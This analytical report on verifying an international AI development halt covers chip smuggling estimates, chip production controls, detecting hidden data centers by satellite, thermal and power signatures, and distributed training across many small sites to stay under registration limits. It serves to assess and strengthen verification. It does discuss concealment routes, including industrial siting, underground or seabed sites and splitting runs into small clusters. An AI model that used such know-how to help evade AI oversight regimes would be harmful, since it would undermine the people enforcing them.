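Epoch AI estimated the smuggling trade from both ends. At the export end, it listed every case it could find in indictments and press investigations. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from Megaspeed and a case involving the American server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

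On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips each. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got a median of 700,000 chips.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either. Averaging the two estimates also makes the final range narrower than both input ranges, even though it adds no evidence.

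The totals cited in the prosecutions overstate what the cases establish. American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that arrived, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors also allege that most of the front company's servers went there. In a smaller case, a plea deal is the basis for believing that 1,776 H100s reached China. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to Quartz.

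Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor calculation from CNAS. Some of the evidence behind all three estimates is thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

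Trade records give a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents if it consisted entirely of AI chips at the prices in the Supermicro case. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is large.

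The most alarming report came from Bloomberg, which in 2025 investigated plans by Chinese companies to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, slightly more than in the running example. The chips were meant for about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, many of them in Xinjiang. Quartz noted that the companies had no American licenses to buy the chips. The plans are weak evidence that the companies ever got them, and Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases does not include these sites.

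One possible source was used chips, since data centers elsewhere would soon replace their H100s with newer models. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* raised this possibility but found no evidence that Chinese companies had tried to get chips this way. A halt would need to keep retired chips from escaping registration in any case, for instance by having inspectors watch their destruction.

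Small purchases also leave records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese procurement records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts with uncredentialed companies. Investigators could see these purchases because the buyers published them, which a covert project would not do.

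### How far smuggling is a guide to a halt

Smugglers did better than the AI Futures Project expects a covert government to do. Epoch AI's median estimate of 3 percent of world compute is about twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and even Epoch AI's low estimate is close to the top. The estimates differ partly because the smugglers had at least two years, whereas the AI Futures Project allows only one and assumes competent American enforcement. Epoch AI also counts chips that authorities later discovered, while the AI Futures Project excludes stockpiles for which there is clear proof.

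Smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers. To supply the project in the running example, a government would have to quietly collect about a seventh of these chips from companies that paid a high price for them.

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China today, so vendors advertise, and journalists can call them to ask about prices. If China joined a halt and enforced it, open sales would stop, which would leave fewer chips for sale but make the remaining trade harder to measure. If the Chinese government were itself the buyer, it could protect its suppliers from its own police.

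Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Much of the rise came from newer and faster chips, since the number of physical chips grew by only about two thirds. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would have brought in the 100,000 H100-equivalents of the running example in eleven weeks. An assessor should therefore assume that China could obtain that many unregistered H100-equivalents before a halt. The evidence does not support the same assumption for other countries, since nobody has documented smuggling on this scale elsewhere.

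### Keeping new chips inside the count

New chips are easier to control than old ones because so few companies can make them. A working AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and packaging, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. ASML's monopoly on lithography machines is another point of control.

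Under the proposed system, inspectors would follow every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production. MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras, count the components at each stage of production and make sure that defective parts are properly disposed of. Otherwise, a factory could record working parts as defective and sell them.

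If these controls worked, inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, at the start of the halt, because no newly made chips could be hidden later. According to *Introducing Plan A*, new chips would be easy to control, since all the relevant companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. That is convincing for TSMC, which has little reason to help a secret Chinese project. Chinese factories are harder to trust, because the government that would have to open them to inspectors might also want the chips for a secret project.

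China's output of advanced AI chips was still small in 2025. American officials estimated that Huawei, its leading designer, could make no more than about 200,000 that year. Huawei's best chip was roughly comparable to the H100, so the running example would have taken half a year of the company's entire production, or ten years if only 5 percent were diverted. Unless output grew a lot, a large diversion from Chinese factories would therefore probably have to happen before inspectors arrived.

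Memory was the tightest constraint, because China produced almost no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own. But Huawei had stockpiled HBM and processor dies, the silicon pieces that hold the circuits, before American controls took effect, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. An inventory that counts only finished chips would miss such a stockpile, so inspectors would also need several years of purchase records for components.

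A secret factory is much less plausible than secret use of a known one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. That could change if better methods allowed dangerous AI to run on simpler chips. Even then, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centers first.

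Theft in transit is harder to rule out. A few stolen shipments would not supply 100,000 chips, but they become more useful as dangerous projects need fewer chips.

### How fast hidden chips wear out

Chips break with time and use, and a covert project could not easily replace them if inspectors controlled new production. MIRI therefore expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall during a halt, but knows of no good estimate of how long the decline would take.

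The losses would reduce the danger only if they outpaced the improvement in methods. The slowest rate of algorithmic progress considered earlier, about a third of today's pace, cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.4 a year. A project would have to lose about 29 percent of its chips every year to offset that gain. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 chips at several illustrative rates of loss. Its last column gives the number of chips that would be needed to do the same work with the methods known at the start of the halt.

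| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Equivalent after 10 years, with methods improving 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10% | 59,000 | 35,000 | 1 million |
| 20% | 33,000 | 11,000 | 310,000 |
| 30% | 17,000 | 2,800 | 82,000 |

A project that lost 10 percent of its chips a year would have a third of them left after a decade, but it could do ten times as much with those as with the whole stock at the start. The last column assumes that the covert team learns of every improvement and that progress continues for all ten years. If a ban on research stopped progress, the project's capacity would instead fall by two thirds.

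A team could also slow its losses by keeping some chips switched off as spares, but it would then have fewer chips to work with at any one time.

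## Searching for hidden data centers by building, heat and power use

Chips that escape registration still need a building, electricity and cooling. By the conversion Koopmanschap and Barten use, a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, which the operators have to remove day and night. These physical demands are the usual reason people give for saying that frontier AI is too large to hide. Whether outsiders would notice such a site also depends on how many ordinary sites use as much power and look the same from above.

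### What outsiders can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what a large data center looks like in ordinary satellite photographs. The main hall is usually the biggest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. Nearby there is often a substation, which is an open lot of transformers and steel frames where high-voltage power arrives. There are often also rows of container-sized emergency diesel generators. Some sites also have gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

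Cooling equipment is the best clue, because few other buildings need so much of it. Chillers remove heat from the data halls. In water-cooled systems, cooling towers then release that heat into the air through fans several feet across, which analysts can count in a good satellite image. But water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, operators in hot countries may put the substation indoors too, and some of Amazon's designs may have no cooling equipment analysts could recognize.

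Construction is easier to spot than operation. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years. During construction, satellites can photograph the cleared ground, the foundations and the steel frame. The foundations may show how many rows of computers the operators plan to install. This evidence would remain even if the building were finished before a halt began, because satellite companies keep and sell their old images.

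Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest using thermal cameras on satellites to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop running. Until recently, the images were too coarse for this. Thermal images from Landsat 8, an American government satellite, have a resolution of 100 meters (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026), and a hall for 10,000 H100s can fit into a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same hall would fill about 160 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful results from it but leaves the work to future research.

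Electricity records can reveal a data center that looks ordinary from above, because its load is high and almost constant, while most commercial buildings use far less power at night. Suppliers' documents could also point to an undeclared site, since data centers need many specialized components besides chips, according to Baker and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

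*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts these methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites are a form of national technical means, monitoring that a state can do without the other side's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures and can view a site from an angle, but the suspected state can close its airspace. Electricity records must come from utilities, which a government running a covert project would probably control.

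Two other methods are of little use for a first search. Ground instruments can detect vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, but somebody has to place them near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Intercepting network traffic is also unlikely to help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

### How many ordinary sites look the same

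The table shows how the signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The power and cooling figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took the number of data centers worldwide from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw with H100s | Usual cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | large groups of cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | some of the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (no separate count) |
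| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, plus millions of commercial customers |

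If there are between a few hundred and 1,325 data centers, inspectors could visit all of them within a year or two, and most have owners who would gladly identify themselves. But Pilz and Heim warned that their count was probably too low because it missed Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves. The industry has also grown a lot since 2023.

Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also draw a large, steady load around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average mine could therefore draw 75 MW, not much less than the 100 MW project in the running example, and the largest could draw 500 MW. Nobody could find a 100 MW project from a country's total electricity use, since it would amount to only 1 percent of what these mines can draw.

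### What the searches so far have found

Joshua Clymer built an automated classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier was not tested in that range.

Clymer's detection of every tested site above 10 MW is weak evidence if the sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many such sites Clymer tested. If there were 20, a method that misses one site in seven would have a 5 percent chance of finding them all. The four misses are not conclusive either, since a method that finds half of all small sites would miss all four one time in sixteen.

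They also don't report how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers, which matters greatly when searching a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, searching a country with a million of them would produce a thousand false leads.

Epoch AI's survey, which located 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, started instead from news, rumors and existing databases, then confirmed each site with satellite images, permits and company statements. When researchers know only the city or county, they sometimes search the area by hand in Google Earth, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. So the survey largely covered sites that somebody had already mentioned. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to find this way and that many sites below 100 MW could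 together hold a lot of compute.

The 15 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a government could find. It is too low for undisguised sites because the search was limited, and it may be far too high for disguised sites because the companies in the survey had little reason to hide and often advertised what they were building.

The Federation of American Scientists closely studied two sites, both already public. One was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 100 MW, the same as the running example. Images from May 2024, five months before the announcement, show two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that identifies the site as a future data center. Later images were much more informative. One from April 2025 shows that the foundations were unfinished, although the company announced that month that the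 steel structures were complete.

The other site was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips. The local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and in April 2025 photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. The aerial photographs proved a violation, but the photographers knew where to look.

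After studying these sites, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. It doubts that analysts could always recognize even the largest ones without knowing their locations, because the buildings can look too generic. This is hard to reconcile with Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW. The most likely explanation is that recognizing a data center in a test sample is much easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country.

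Choosing which of millions of buildings to examine more closely would be a bigger obstacle to a wider search than money. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so covering all of China once would cost around $144 million at the lowest price. A government could afford that, and large states also have their own satellites.

### Why the limit is near 10,000 H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them. They rely on Clymer's result and on the economics of cooling. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are worth buying only above about 5 to 10 MW. Below that, operators use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or an office building.

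A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

This is a reasonable argument, but 3 percent of a million small buildings would still be 30,000. Analysts would have to rely on the size and position of the cooling towers. A data center's towers are tall and stand in rows on the ground, while an office building's are smaller and often on the roof. The percentages also cover only commercial buildings. Factories often have cooling towers too, and a covert project is more likely to look like a factory than an office.

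The limit of 10,000 chips is rough. Koopmanschap and Barten say that it rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The underlying limit is 10 MW of power. Dividing that by the power that an H100 and its server use gives 10,000 chips, so the number would differ for chips that use more or less power.

### What concealment changes

Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They had no hidden data centers to study, did not model how well concealment would work, and call the whole question under-investigated. An assessor should therefore treat the range as a gap in the evidence rather than as proof that anyone could keep a site of that size hidden for years.

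An underground site hides the building, but workers must still remove the excavated rock, bring in power and get the heat out. The best-known precedent is an Iranian nuclear facility deep inside a mountain near Natanz. Satellites could not photograph its halls, so analysts at CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, tracked the number of workers at the site and linked some changes in that number to excavation and construction (Defense One, 2021).

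The case is encouraging, but the mountain was just south of a nuclear complex that other governments had watched for years, whereas a data center could be almost anywhere. Analysts also have no record of the sites that stayed hidden, so they cannot use the ones they found to estimate what share they missed.

Operators could in principle put a data center on the seabed, where satellites can't see it. Teague and colleagues examined this for 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the running example, and found that power and cooling were manageable but that repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Teague and colleagues also expect satellites to detect the unusual shipyard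 work and cable laying, and conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide a data center on land.

Frequent breakdowns are also a problem for hidden sites on land. A large training run needs technicians and spare parts close by at all times, and each additional worker might reveal the site.

Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest hiding place to set up, because deliveries and staff look routine and there is little construction to notice. A site beside heavy industry is even harder to detect. Elsewhere, the best clue is too much cooling and power for a small building, but that clue is of little use next to a plant that already has cooling towers, a large substation and a constant load. Inspectors would then need the plant's own records to check whether its power use matched its output.

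Satellites can photograph military bases as well as anything else, and rival intelligence agencies already watch many of them closely. But bases often have their own power supply, outsiders expect secrecy there, and the host country has a plausible reason to turn inspectors away. A commenter on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians* objected that classified sites would not be open to inspection. Another replied that a refusal would justify sabotage or other pressure, as with nuclear enrichment plants. That response works for one suspicious building, but few states would threaten a rival over every closed base it has.

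A project that generates its own electricity would not appear in utility records. But gas turbines are visible from above, as xAI's were, and they need a steady supply of fuel. Off-grid power is suspicious only while it is unusual, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power could make it normal.

They also argue that images and power records are independent, so a site that looks ordinary may still have an odd electrical load. This is true of sites that nobody is hiding, but a government hiding one would try to suppress both signs, and a location beside a smelter weakens both. An assessor who multiplied the chances of escaping each kind of detection, as if they were independent, would therefore overestimate the chance of finding a hidden site.

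### Telling training from inference

Most halts would let people keep using existing AI models, so many data centers full of AI chips would stay open. The search would be much easier if outsiders could tell sites that train models from sites that only run them.

Satellite images probably can't show what an AI data center is being used for. Scher and Thiergart think they are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes that a single AI data center may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, so the building and its cooling reveal little about which of these is going on.

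Power use over time is a more promising sign. The chips in a large training run work in step, so the load stays high for weeks and drops sharply when the run stops, while a site that serves the public is busier by day than by night. *Methods for uncovering covert AI training* (Cankaya, 2024) included power patterns among the signs that might reveal training, but it was a student project meant to explore basic feasibility. Training would also be harder to distinguish from running AI models for research around the clock. A covert project that relied on AI systems to make up for a small staff would need to run them this way, so proof that a hidden site was doing only inference would not show that it was harmless.

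Under the MIRI draft, outside observers would mostly not need to work out what a data center's chips are used for, because having more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility would be a violation regardless of use. Observers would only have to find unlisted sites, and inspectors would check how chips are used at the listed ones. If a halt instead banned training but left inference sites unregistered, a covert project would look the same from outside as hundreds of legal businesses.

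Owners can also hide chips at registered sites. Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of Colossus from its cooling equipment and got a range of 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. That range is 300 MW wide, three times the running example's total consumption. An owner could keep 100,000 extra chips on a campus of that size and an outside observer could not tell. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that inspectors check data centers for hidden rooms and that security cameras record any attempt to move or tamper with chips.

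*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians* would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to their work logs and messages. Under its proposal, the two countries would find hidden projects mainly by comparing chip sales with declared chips, and would use satellite images and electricity data only as an extra precaution. That limited role seems about right, given how little anyone has tested these methods on hidden sites.

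### How newer chips shrink the target

The estimate of 100 MW for the running example assumes H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Published figures vary even for these chips. Teague and colleagues estimate that the chips alone draw 70 MW and the whole cluster, with servers and network, about 150 MW.

Newer chips do the same work with much less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* tracks a data center in Nebraska that uses Google's own chips. In September 2026, the site had an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, which would be more than four times the compute with less than twice the power.

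The table applies each of these ratios to the running example and then to the 10 MW limit.

| Basis | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 100,000 | H100-equivalents at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teague and colleagues, H100s with servers and network | 1.5 kW | 150 MW | 6,700 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.2 kW | 119 MW | 8,400 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, H100s | 1.0 kW | 100 MW | 10,000 |
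| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 44 MW | 23,000 |

The Omaha figures leave out the power used for cooling, so the true totals would be somewhat higher. They are also averages over several generations of chips, and a site with only the newest chips would be more efficient.

At 44 MW, the running example would still be well above the 10 MW limit, but it would no longer be among the very large sites that analysts know best. The Federation of American Scientists mainly studied data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW.

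Newer chips make more difference to the smaller project, which has 10,000 chips and a stolen frontier model. With H100s, it is at the limit. With the 2028 mix of chips, it would draw 4.4 MW, which is low enough to manage without cooling towers and only a little more than the largest site Clymer's classifier missed. An assessor planning for a halt in 2028 should assume that a satellite search would not find it, even if nobody had tried to hide it.

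The argument that frontier AI uses too much energy to hide is most convincing for the largest projects. A gigawatt would power about 840,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's current efficiency, which is close to the total number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing. A covert team would not need to build on that scale during a halt.

If inspectors controlled new chip production, a hidden project could not switch to more efficient chips after the halt began. A project with H100s would still be using them ten years later, and its power use for a given task would fall only as fast as its methods improved.

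## Checking whether many small sites could replace one large one

Searches by satellite and power use depend on a covert project keeping its chips together. If the project in the running example spread its 100,000 chips over 6,250 sites of 16, each site would draw about 16 kilowatts, and nobody could pick it out from above. In principle, the project could still use distributed training, which means training one model on chips at many sites linked by ordinary networks. How well this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange and how much training they lose by exchanging less.

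### Why training normally happens in one place

Developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each group calculates how to change every weight to fit its share better. The groups then average these changes and apply them, so they start the next step with identical copies. Because every weight has its own change, each step requires an exchange as large as the model. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips update each other several times a second.

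Jaime Sevilla works out what this would mean over the internet in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The example is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending the changes and receiving the average takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 bits

A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps) would need eight days for one exchange. The training run had about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. A business line of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would cut that to 32 years. The network ports on a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can carry 28,800 Gbps, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* At that speed, one exchange takes 1.5 seconds and all of them take four days.

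### How developers reduce the traffic

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

shared update = average over all sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

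The sites apply this update to the common model and start again. In the original experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the traffic 500-fold.

Later versions of DiLoCo removed other obstacles. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time and lets the sites keep training during the transfer. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) adds a central computer that merges results from whichever sites have sent them. If one site breaks down, the others can keep training and it can rejoin later.

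Developers can also send less data in each exchange. A site sends only its largest changes, rounds them heavily, and carries the remainder over to the next exchange. One run that exchanged data every 30 steps made each upload 146 times smaller this way. With those settings, the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example would fall to a little over one year. That estimate is optimistic for a large network, because each site in that run also had to download every other site's update.

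Splitting training across many sites wastes computing. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and an average of several good copies can be worse than any one of them. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6, but this is far beyond the range of the experiments.

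### What developers have trained over the internet

The table lists three training runs over the open internet. The FLOP figure for Pluralis-8B uses the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token (word fragment) of training data.

| Model | Weights | Total FLOP | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 | chips computed 82% of the time |
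| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | chips computed 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 | 63% as efficient as an H100 data center |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable chips could join, with rewards for useful work. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, called the run the largest published one based on DiLoCo as of May.

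Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Under the MIRI draft, it would have needed approval but would not have been banned, because it stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Its sites were also larger than a covert project would want. Each was supposed to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about 18 H100-equivalents, so each would have had to register. INTELLECT-1's sites typically had eight H100s, which is under the registration limit, but that run used only an eighth of Covenant-72B's compute.

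Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026) explains that each participant held only one section of the model and passed results along to the next. This lets small machines train a model that none of them could hold alone, and no participant ever has the full weights.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims in a press release that it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. In the same release, the company announced a public retraining that outsiders could check. Until they do, leaving the model out of the comparison is safer. A model's size is also a poor measure of the compute used to train it.

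### Linking a few large campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes these community projects from training across a few large data centers owned by one company. The second kind is much closer to the frontier. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

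*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. In the paper's tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, while the conventional method needed 198 Gbps.

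Epoch AI sketched the largest example, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of new fiber-optic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. This design helps companies that can't get enough power in one place, but it doesn't help hide a project, because even the smallest site would draw three times as much power as the whole running example.

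### Why volunteer networks are a poor guide to a state project

The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that volunteers could supply enough chips.

Two earlier networks suggest a range for how large a distributed training run could be. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on an AI data center would allow a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Sevilla concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but expects them to stay behind the frontier this decade.

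A government that has already hidden 100,000 chips doesn't need volunteers' computers. At 40 percent utilization, the chips in the running example would be 16 times as fast as Folding@home at its peak. Sevilla's other conclusion, that slow connections are unlikely to limit distributed training any time soon, matters more for such a project. That conclusion depends on combining methods that developers have mostly tested separately and on smaller models, so some of them may fail at scale.

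### MIRI's test of its own 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share links faster than 25 Gbps, or work together over a network. It therefore already forbids distributed training on unregistered sites. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban would be hard to enforce, because the owner of one small site could deny that it was part of anything larger.

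Rahman, of MIRI, reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to see what a network of small sites could achieve. In the simulation, each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbps connection. The project lasts up to two years, which Rahman calculates is the longest sensible run if a halt slowed improvement in methods to 50 percent a year.

The simulator applies two discounts to the computing that the chips perform:

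useful compute = compute performed × efficiency × model quality

The first discount accounts for the losses when copies of the model at different sites drift apart and when the sites compress the updates they exchange. The second accounts for the limited size of model that a small site can hold. Past a certain point, using compute to train a small model on more data achieves less than using it to train a larger model. The table gives the training compute after the first discount, then the useful compute after both.

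| Training compute reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Two unregistered sites are enough to break MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. After that, the returns from adding sites fall steeply. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 100 and the useful compute by only about 3.

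The largest network has 75,296 H100s, three quarters as many as the running example. A single data center with the same chips could perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in two years at 40 percent utilization, about 90 times the network's useful compute. The two discounts account for a factor of 12, and most of the rest is presumably time the chips spend waiting for data. If the running example were split into sites this small, its useful compute over two years would be little more than 4 percent of Grok 4's, whereas at a single site it could match Grok 4's compute in 146 days.

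These figures are hard to reconcile with Rahman's conclusion that distributed training on such small sites could produce models as capable as the current frontier. Rahman argues that the quality discount is too harsh, because companies often train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run. That argument is reasonable for moderate amounts of extra data, but the model in the largest network gets 51 times the ideal ratio of data to weights. The results also fall short of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold at which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set their bans.

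### How far the simulator goes beyond the experiments

The simulator extrapolates well beyond published results. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided one check at a larger size and did better than several of the simulator's assumptions.

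The results for large networks are the least certain, since they depend on splitting one model across sites. With more pessimistic assumptions about the data passed between the model's sections, useful compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half. The simulator also assumes that the project never runs out of fresh training data, that every site finishes on time, and that the developers will risk a two-year run, all of which favor the evader. On the other hand, Rahman expects methods to improve, and generally assumed that performance beyond the tested range would be worse than the trend suggests.

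The two-site result is much better supported, because it involves a model only slightly larger than Covenant-72B and far fewer sites. The evidence is therefore strongest for the finding that small violations of the MIRI draft would be cheap, and weakest for the claim about thousands of sites, which matters most for the running example.

### What the memory limit changes

The original rule measured only chip speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. More memory lets each site hold a larger model and reduces waste.

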